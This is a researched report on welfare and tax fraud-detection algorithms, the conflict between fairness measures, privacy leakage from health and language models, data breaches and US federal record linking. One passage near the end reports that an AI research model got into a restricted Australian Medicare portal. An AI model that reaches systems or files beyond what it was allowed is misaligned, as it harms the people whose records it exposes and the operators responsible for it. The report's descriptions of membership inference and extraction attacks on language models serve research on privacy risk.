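| Mother with money problems, compared with a man with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother, compared with a single Dutch man | over 5 times |

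The city had refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally left it in the code of some charts it sent the journalists. Because the data did not record who had been in breach, the journalists could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women or migrants. They could show only that it treated otherwise identical people differently. Some of the people they invented for the test were also unlikely, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

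Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said its own tests had found similar bias. It had changed the selection of variables four times without removing the bias, and it concluded that language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city never used it. According to the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists it as out of use since early 2022.

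### Three kinds of fairness that conflict

Three measures come up most often in disputes over these models:

- **Equal selection rates.** The model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal false alarm rates.** Among people who have done nothing wrong, the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Calibration.** A given score means the same chance of a breach in every group. If a model only flags people or leaves them alone, this requires its flags to have the same precision in each group.

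Equal flag rates, equal precision and equal false alarm rates each sound like reasonable tests of fairness, but a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot meet all three if the groups have different rates of breach. Take two groups of 100 claimants, with 50 people in breach in group A and 20 in group B. If the model flags the same number in each group and the same share of those flags are correct, it must wrongly flag the same number in each, say four. But 50 people in group A did nothing wrong, compared with 80 in group B, so the false alarm rates are 4 ÷ 50, or 8%, and 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Any other number of wrong flags above zero would also give unequal rates.

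An agency therefore has to choose. Here are three models that each satisfy one measure for the same two groups:

| What the agency equalises | Flagged, A and B | Precision, A and B | False alarm rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40 and 40 | 90% and 40% | 8% and 30% |
| False alarm rate | 45 and 24 | 89% and 67% | 10% and 10% |
| Precision | 50 and 20 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 5% |

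With equal precision, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. Agencies tend to prefer this measure because it reflects how well they use investigators' time. Civil rights groups usually care more about how likely innocent people are to be investigated.

The conflict prevents a model from meeting all the measures perfectly, but an agency can still improve on several at once, since a more accurate model can reduce false alarms in both groups. The conflict disappears when the groups have the same base rate, which mattered in Sweden.

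### Sweden's parents

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, began using machine learning to choose claims for investigation in 2013. The agency refused for three years to give journalists data on its model for temporary parental benefit. They eventually got some from the government inspectorate that oversees the agency. The inspectorate had used the same data for a critical report in 2018. The data cover 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random.

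Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate how often each group made mistakes, then compared the groups on all three measures:

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | about 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
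| Income below the median, compared with above | about 3 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

The result for women is the hardest to defend. The model selected women 1.5 times as often as men, although women in the random sample did not make more mistakes. Its flags were also slightly less precise for women. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in mistakes. If about a fifth of claims contained a mistake, the sample could miss a gap of up to five percentage points between the sexes, but even a gap that large would not explain the difference in selection rates.

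Whether the model was fair to people with a foreign background depends on the measure. Its flags were correct more often for them than for people with a Swedish background, which the agency could cite as evidence that it was not targeting them unfairly. But among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as others to face an investigation. They also accounted for a larger share of the model's flags than of the mistakes in the random sample, while the model missed more of the mistakes made by people with a Swedish background.

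The data came as separate files for sex, income and so on, so the journalists could not check combinations such as women with a foreign background. They also could not see the model's inputs, and the model may have changed since 2017.

Försäkringskassan rejected the inspectorate's report but later designed its own fairness test. The test compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The group fails if the second share is at least double the first, at most half of it, or more than 30 percentage points away from it. The agency examines only the groups that fail any further. It compares each one's share of the selected people with its share of the mistakes found among them, and allows a gap of 10 percentage points. If a group fails this comparison too, the matter goes to a unit in the legal department, which can still approve the model.

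These limits are generous. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall to 22%, or about one man for every 3.5 women, before they failed the first test. The second test is also easy to pass. Suppose the model selects 600 women and 400 men, and 240 people in each group have made mistakes. Its precision is 40% for women and 60% for men, but women make up 60% of the people selected and 50% of those with mistakes, which is just within the limit. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only the group with higher education failed the first test, because its share had halved, and every group passed the second.

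The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that being selected is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. Amnesty International reports that people wrongly flagged have complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their benefits. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency had used its models despite objections from regulators and its own data protection officer.

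### How the Swedish model ended

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the welfare agency's model in June 2025. The agency had already stopped using the model when it replied in September. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because there was no longer anything to examine (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to check it against the EU's new AI law (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because it now receives absence data from employers.

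Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiles elsewhere. Since October 2025 it has used fixed rules to pick out people who may have worked while drawing sickness benefit. It sends the selected cases to the tax agency, which checks whether an employer reported paying the person for the same period. Staff then review the cases that look most worth investigating. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) notes that a match does not prove an error.

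This design has an advantage over a score based on income and family circumstances because the wage reports concern what the claimant actually did. The agency can also limit them to the months it needs, which avoids the averaging that produced false debts in Australia and Michigan. But fixed rules can still select some groups more often than others. The agency had until 2 November 2026 to tell the government how well the check works. Its evaluation plan includes the share of reviewed cases with a wrong payment and the cost of the reviews, but no comparison with randomly chosen cases and no results by sex or background. Without these, the evaluation could not show whether the rules work better than random selection or which groups they burden.

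Riksrevisionen studied seven Swedish agencies and found that they rarely look for ethnic discrimination in their decisions unless someone complains. Försäkringskassan has compared how often it rejects claims from people born in Sweden and from people born abroad, but only the police have used such a comparison to look for discrimination.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began work on a model called Smart Check in 2019, with the other Dutch scandals in mind. The city meant it to replace the caseworkers who decide which new benefit applications need investigation. More than half of the investigations those caseworkers requested found nothing wrong, according to city figures quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped the model would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them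 justified, and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used only 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. They chose a type of model whose calculations staff could follow, and asked outside experts to review it. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The first version still treated groups differently, because some of the 15 facts differ between them. Lighthouse Reports published its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Expressed per 1,000 people in each group, they show how the choice of measure changes the verdict:

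| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that needed investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| False alarm rate | 26% | 44% |

Innocent non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants, but flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to flag men wrongly than women.

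### What reweighting fixed and what it moved

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, to break the link between nationality and needing investigation. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases had needed investigation, compared with 40 of 100 Western ones. Each non-Western case that needed investigation would count as 0.83 of a case, so the 60 add up to 50. Each one that did not would count as 1.25, so the 40 also add up to 50. Western cases would count as 1.25 if they needed investigation and 0.83 if they did not. Half of each group then appears to need investigation, so facts that stand in for nationality become less useful for prediction.

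It worked on the measure the city had chosen, making Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected from the conflict between the measures. Full-time parents already had more false alarms than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for it. Men remained as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

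Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that correcting the bias by nationality would not protect people with a combination of traits, such as migrant women, and that bias against such groups would be hard to detect. A council representing benefit claimants had already asked the city to stop scoring applicants, arguing that this was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

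The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the trial to June to August, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* to April to July.) The model flagged more people than expected, and its flags were correct no more often than caseworkers' choices had been. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

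The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the real population. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the trial included 800 men and 800 women and a tenth of them were wrongly flagged, a 22% gap would mean that about 88 of those flagged were women and 72 were men, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

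The project manager wanted another year of testing, but the alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. The register lists Smart Check as out of use.

Applications went back to caseworkers, who in the city's tests were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has pointed out that by stopping the model, the city also chose to keep a biased process. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify using Smart Check, which showed the same two biases in the trial and was no more accurate. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. A false alarm in that search would lead to a letter rather than an investigation.

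### Denmark, France and the United Kingdom

Much less is known about the other three systems. Udbetaling Danmark, which pays most Danish benefits, links registers on millions of residents, including claimants' relatives and household members. The data cover addresses, citizenship, housing, work, income, health and education. Its models produce a list of people for investigation. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reports that the agency was using about 60 such models in 2019. Amnesty concluded that they risk discriminating against migrants and people with unusual living arrangements. Its researchers studied the law, the use of data and people's experiences, but did not measure error rates. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one of the agency's contractors refused to give Amnesty's researchers details of its contract, citing confidentiality. *Udbetaling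 Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), an article in a Nordic law journal, finds sex discrimination in the models for child benefits, and adds that the public has very little access to the criteria they use.

According to some accounts, a Danish model that looks for people who claim benefits while secretly living abroad is wrong about roughly 90% of the people it flags, but this figure is unconfirmed. Even if it is correct, whether the model is better than random checks depends on how common the fraud is. If 1% of claimants secretly live abroad, a model whose flags are right 10% of the time is ten times better than random checks, but if 10% do, it is no better. In both cases, nine in ten of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on what an investigation involves.

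France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, arguing that the algorithm discriminates against people with low incomes and disabilities.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions checked the model it uses to look for possible fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Its internal assessment of February 2024, released through a freedom of information request, found statistically significant differences between groups in whom the model referred for investigation and in the outcomes. These affected every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. "Statistically significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With many thousands of cases, even a tiny difference can pass that test, so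 the finding doesn't show how large the differences are. To judge that, the public would need the rates for each group, as in the Swedish data. In July 2025 civil rights groups were still criticising the department for a lack of transparency about its use of AI.

### Who gets a tax audit in the United States

The same questions arise when a tax authority chooses whom to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated race from names and neighbourhoods and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

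Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants. In simulations, the gap depended heavily on the goal used to select returns. A model that looked for the most unpaid tax would not have audited Black taxpayers more than others. Models designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to audit Black taxpayers more.

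Whom a model selects for audit depends on the agency's goal. Suppose a low-paid worker's tax return has a 90% chance of containing a wrongly claimed credit of $2,000, and a business owner's has a 40% chance of hiding $20,000 in unpaid tax. An agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible would pick the worker, while one that wants to recover money would pick the business owner, because the expected recovery is $8,000 rather than $1,800. Business audits usually take more staff time, so the comparison also depends on costs. But the first agency could report excellent precision while concentrating its audits on poorer people, and its accuracy figures would not reveal this.

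In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the finding that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. Later that year, he said the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the earned income tax credit and similar credits.

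## Can personal records leak out of a model or the store behind it?

Benefit and tax agencies are at least entitled to hold the records they use to score people. Personal data can also reach someone with no right to it, by four routes:

- A person who knows a few facts about someone finds their record in a pseudonymised file.
- An attacker works out from a model's behaviour that someone's record was in its training data.
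- A generative model repeats parts of the records it was trained on.
- A thief copies the database itself.

Most of the proven harm has come from released files and stolen databases. Researchers have found little leakage from models trained on coded hospital records, and much more from a language model fine-tuned on written patient notes.

### Finding a known person in a released file

In August 2016 Australia's health department published the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people, a 10% sample of the population. The files listed subsidised doctor's visits, tests and prescriptions, some dating back to 1984. The department had replaced the identity numbers of patients and doctors with codes and shifted the dates by up to two weeks. Within weeks Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne had worked out how to reverse the doctors' codes,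 and the department took the files down, though anyone who had downloaded them still had a copy.

*Health Data in an Open World* (2017) describes a search of the file for records that fitted public facts about well-known people, such as a year of birth and the date of an operation or a child's birth. Without needing to break the patients' codes, the researchers found unique matches for seven people, including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer. Each match would reveal the rest of that person's billing history.

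A unique match in a sample can still be wrong. If two people in the country fit the known facts and only one is in the sample, the match looks unique, but there is an even chance that the person being sought is the other one. Culnane and colleagues used a second public dataset to show that some of their matches were almost certainly right.

If only one record in a whole-population register matches the known facts about a person, it must be that person's, because everyone who fits those facts is in the register. About 190 living Finns share any given date of birth, and about 95 of them are women. Adding a wedding date, which FinRegistry also holds, will usually narrow the match to one person.

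### Was this person in the training data?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was used to train a model. It matters most when the training data cover a particular group. The Swedish model of deaths after psychosis, for example, was trained on 20,000 patients, so anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was among them would learn the neighbour's diagnosis. Membership reveals nothing when the data come from a register that covers the whole population.

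The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method. The attacker trains substitute models on data they control, so they know which records each model was trained on. They learn how confidence differs between those records and others, then look for the same difference in the target model.

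Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tried a simpler attack on EHRMamba2, a model that generates the next events in a patient's hospital record. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The researchers scored 10,000 samples by the probability the model gave to the least expected events in each. Training patients scored slightly higher than others, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the attack used up to 1,024 tokens of each person's record, so much that someone who already had them would have little left to learn.

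Attacks on general language models have had similar results. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes that common attacks often do no better than chance on pre-training text, and can seem more effective than they are when the seen and unseen records differ in other ways. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets are more exposed. It also cites an attack on a clinical language model that found limited but measurable leakage.

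### Does a hospital model remember one patient?

A model might also reveal what is in a record. This is hard to test because a good medical model can make correct predictions about people whose records it was not trained on. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that when a prompt included a very low count of one type of immune cell, EHRMamba2 often generated an HIV diagnosis, which a doctor might also suspect. Another prompt described a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after falls, with almost no other detail, and the model generated alcohol abuse 31% of the time. That result is harder to explain as medical inference, although falls and drinking do go together.

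The test covered three kinds of sensitive diagnosis: infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. The model's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 when it had only basic facts such as age, and between 0.72 and 0.75 when it had the first 50 codes of a patient's record. More information improves predictions for any patient, so the increase doesn't prove that the model had memorized these patients' records.

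Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a GPT-2-style model with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They ran every test on both patients in the training data and patients outside it, to separate memorisation from prediction.

In one test, researchers gave the model the opening of a patient's record, just long enough to be unique in the training data, and had it generate the rest 20 times. They did this for 300 patients from the training data and 300 others, all of whom had a diagnosis of depression later in their records. The model generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for the training patients and 16.8% for the others, compared with 11% to 12% for patients without depression. Since about 12% of all patients have the diagnosis, an attacker who took every generated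 depression diagnosis as true would be right about 17% of the time. The prompts were deliberately short, so the test does not rule out leakage when an attacker knows more.

In another test, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. A model can recover such a label only by remembering the patient. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients, where chance is 0.5, and 0.500 for other patients. The model had therefore retained something, but it recalled few labels with confidence. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered their labels perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

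These are averages, and a few badly exposed patients would hardly change them. Tonekaboni and colleagues point to people whose diagnosis appears only once in the data and to patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the collection. Both groups are easier to recognise, and a model has fewer similar people to learn from. When the researchers prompted EHRMamba2 with an age and a rare code, two codes gave worrying results, but these were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, both sensitive diagnoses of the kind the attack was looking for. The researchers identify who would suffer most from a leak, but give little evidence that these patients' records leak more often.

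### A language model that repeated patients' notes

Written notes are much easier for a model to repeat. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. The share of cases where its first suggestion was right rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. The researchers left names and dates in the records to see what the model would repeat.

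They gave the model the beginning of a record and checked whether its continuation copied at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original:

| Length of the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The figures before fine-tuning are above zero partly because hospital notes are full of stock phrases. In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. Some of the names are probably doctors', since the paper's example of a leaked name is that of the doctor who signed a scan report. The attacker needs the start of the patient's note, which limits who could carry out the attack.

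Removing names first would only partly help. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that closely resembled the original notes and found 30 identifying details that the automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive items that fall outside the usual definition of identifying data, including substance abuse and family trauma. Stopping training earlier wouldn't have solved the problem either, because in a related model, copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

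One crude way to compare these experiments is to divide the number of parameters by the number of records, which gives an idea of how much room a model has to store each one:

| Model | Parameters per training record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital model, 228,508 patients | about 220 | Random labels recovered slightly better than chance |
| Hospital model, 1,000 patients | 49,500 | Random labels recovered perfectly |
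| Llama 3, fine-tuned on 10,000 notes | 800,000 | 3,192 identifying details reproduced |

Delphi-2M has five or six parameters per person and life2vec around ten, so they probably store very little about a typical person. This ratio doesn't account for how long each record is or how often the model is trained on it, so it can't replace a test.

No published leakage test appears to cover a model trained on a whole national register. The closest example is Foresight, which was trained on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people in England. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute called privacy in powerful generative health models an unsolved problem and said such models should stay under strict NHS control. The hospital experiments suggest that a model trained on so many people would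 memorize little about most of them. But a national dataset also includes everyone with a very rare disease, and a low average level of memorization is least reassuring for them.

### A mathematical limit on what a model can reveal

Tests can find a leak but cannot prove that there is none. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one person,

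P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one person's records added or removed. M is the training method, which includes deliberate randomness, so it can produce different models from the same data. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that give Maria a high risk score, and P is the probability that the result is in S. The number e is about 2.718. The privacy loss ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's records can change the probabilities, with 0 meaning not at all. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail, usually much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

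Suppose an attacker starts with an even chance of being right that Maria is in the data. If δ is negligible, the formula limits how sure the model can make them:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty that Maria is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Still, an agency that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε tells people very little about how well their records are protected. The US Census Bureau used an ε of about 17 for data on people in the 2020 census counts it published for redrawing electoral districts. At that level the formula guarantees almost no privacy, although the noise may still hinder real attackers.

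Differential privacy's guarantee covers one person at a time. Registers link relatives, and a family's records may reveal facts about each member, such as an inherited disease. For a group, the limit on privacy loss, ε, is multiplied by the group's size, so an ε of 1 for one person becomes 4 for a household of four.

Differentially private training caps how much any one person's record can alter the model at each step, then adds random noise. Both reduce accuracy, mostly for small groups. The effect of noise is easiest to see in a published count. With a standard method at ε = 0.5, the count is off by 2 on average, which is an error of 0.1% for a disease with 2,000 patients but 50% for a disease with four.

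Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, measured the effect of private training on models that predict deaths in intensive care and read chest X-rays. Accuracy fell steeply as they strengthened the privacy guarantee, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions. This follows from the method, because the cap and the noise hide records that are unlike the rest. A private model is therefore likely to work worst for the people most at risk of being recognised. The same noise matters less when there are more records, so a national register covering millions of people suits this kind of training better than a single hospital's data, though the noise will still hide a disease with four patients in the whole country.

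### Synthetic people

Some data holders want to release invented records from a generative model instead of real ones. Researchers can use them to write and test software before they get access to the real data, and students can practise on them. Invented records are not meant to describe real people, but a model that has memorised its training data can still reproduce someone's history in them.

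The usual check measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one. Delphi-2M's synthetic histories passed a check of this kind, but an average can again hide a few copied records. If a program generated 400,000 histories and 100 were exact copies of real patients' histories, the copies would make up 0.025% of the file and barely change the average distance.

In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) attacked several kinds of synthetic data and found that they balanced privacy and usefulness no better than older methods of anonymising records. They also found it hard to predict which people would be protected. A developer can train the generator with differential privacy, which gives its output the same guarantee but weakens rare patterns in the synthetic data. Synthetic records are a sensible way to prepare an analysis,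 which researchers should then run on the real data inside the secure environment. They're a poor basis for conclusions about rare diseases or small minorities.

### Stealing the store

None of these methods helps if someone copies the original files. The databases that agencies use every day are harder to protect than research copies, because staff need names, addresses and bank details to pay or treat people.

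The best-known Nordic case is the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company that also treated patients on behalf of the public health service. A hacker took records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes, from a badly protected database. The notes were stored with patients' names and identity numbers, so the hacker could identify patients without AI or record matching. In late September 2020 the hacker demanded a ransom from the company. In October the hacker posted some of the notes online, then emailed patients individually, asking each for about €200 to keep their records private. In 2024 a Finnish court sentenced a man to more than six years in prison.

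The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and most working-age benefits, is a much larger target. It detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and confirmed two days later that it had been deliberately attacked, according to the Associated Press report *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). The department took several services offline as a precaution. Payments continued, but the country's 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online accounts, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), which cites The Independent. The accounts were working again by 3 December, though the DWP warned that access might come and go at first (Peters, 2026, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*).

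It is still unclear whether the attackers took anything. Martin (2026), *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, quotes the department as saying it has found "no evidence of customer data loss", although some affected systems held personal data. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools, while his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested they had. The government has not said which agency made this assessment, what the tools did or whom it suspects.

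AI models can now get into restricted systems themselves. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted Australian portal for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia in September and said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. Kitson (2026), in *Australia condemns OpenAI after AI breach in health portal*, reports that the model did reach confidential files. Human insiders can also put records at risk, as a whistleblower alleged in 2025 about the copying of US Social Security data.

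Early statements about what thieves took are often incomplete. In an attack discovered in 2025, criminals broke into the systems of the Legal Aid Agency, which helps people in England and Wales pay for lawyers. The government had told the public that the stolen data went back to 2007, but in October 2026 the minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that some records were older and that the earliest confirmed one dated from 1978 (*Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident*, 2026). Depending on the person, the stolen data may include names, addresses, dates of birth and financial details. Establishing this took well over a year of analysis, so the DWP's finding of no evidence within a week of the attack is weak reassurance. The agency could also have reduced the loss by deleting records it no longer needed.

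## What can a government do once its records are joined?

A government can decide to use the records it holds for a new purpose, whereas a thief would have to break in to misuse them. Using data collected for one purpose for another is called function creep. It can be useful, as when researchers study hospital billing records. It can also mean that immigration officers look for people at the addresses they gave a tax office. The largest current example is in the United States, where President Donald Trump's administration has been linking federal records since early 2025.

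### The case for joining federal records

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to all their unclassified records, and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up that January, sought access to the systems of dozens of agencies (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025, *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*).

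Federal agencies estimated that they made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, has separately estimated that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

Critics reply that most improper payments are not fraud. Nearly four fifths of Medicaid's estimated improper payments for 2024 came from missing documentation, so some of that money went to people who were entitled to it. Social Security's inspector general found that less than 1% of the benefits paid between 2015 and 2022 were improper.

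Linking records sometimes recovers money. When the Treasury gained access to Social Security's full list of deaths, it prevented or recovered $31 million in wrong payments in five months. The check needed no information about living people.

Sharing records can also cost the government money. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated in 2025 that it could lose about $313 billion in tax over ten years if immigrants without legal status stopped filing returns for fear that their details would reach immigration officers. The figure depends heavily on how many people would stop filing, which nobody knows.

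### Which records went where

| Records | What the administration did or sought | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Gave DOGE access; connected the files to a citizenship check | Supreme Court allowed both while lawsuits continue |
| Tax | Gave taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers | Blocked |
| Medicaid | Gave enrollees' details to immigration officers | Allowed basic details but not health records in the states that sued |
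| Food aid (SNAP) | Demanded recipients' data from states | Blocked in states that sued |
| Cash aid for families (TANF) | Sought wide access to recipients' data | States sued in August 2026 |

The tax case has the clearest evidence of wrongdoing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. The law allows such a request only if ICE already has an address for the person. A judge found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times, including by answering requests that had random digits in place of a ZIP code, according to a Courthouse News report quoted in *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (2026), a post on the forum Drudge Retort. In September 2026 a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld a November 2025 order blocking the sharing (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals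 Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

States brought most of the benefits cases. ABC News' *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions* (2026) reports that more than 20 states and the District of Columbia filed the TANF suit. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Opposess Trump Administration's Plan* (2026) reports that states have also won a second order protecting SNAP data and have asked a court to enforce its limits on sharing large Medicaid files with ICE.

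In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security oversight. The agency said it knew of no breach, and the claim remains an allegation. In January 2026, however, the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.

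### How SAVE checks a voter

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, or SAVE, dates from a 1986 law. For decades, benefit offices used it to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election offices rarely used it because they had to pay for each search, look people up one at a time and supply an immigration number that voters don't give when they register (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*).

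In 2025 U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that runs SAVE, removed all three obstacles. A check now works like this:

1. A state uploads a file of voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE sends these to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which searches its own records.
3. The SSA reports whether the details match, whether the person has died, and a letter for citizenship. A means a US citizen, and B means a legal immigrant allowed to work.
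4. If the SSA's file does not show a citizen, DHS searches other databases.
5. SAVE either confirms citizenship or asks the state for more information. If it still can't confirm it, the state must ask the voter for proof.

The SSA's citizenship code is often out of date. Suppose Elena moved to the United States in 2012, received a Social Security number and became a citizen in 2019. Unless she told the SSA, its records may still list her as a non-citizen (code B). DHS holds the record of her naturalisation, but in 2025 SAVE could search it only with her immigration number, which election offices seldom have. SAVE could therefore wrongly flag her as a non-citizen.

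A USCIS official said on a recorded call that staff had tested the new version and deployed it within two weeks, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026). DHS later added passport data, which cleared some of the people it had flagged.

### How many citizens did SAVE flag?

Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced 2,724 potential noncitizens. Missouri checked about 6,000 voters whose eligibility it already had reason to doubt. Local officials then recognised, among those flagged, neighbours, colleagues and people they had helped register to vote at naturalisation ceremonies.

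| County | Voters flagged | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 were citizens |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 were citizens, 14 were not, 58 unresolved |
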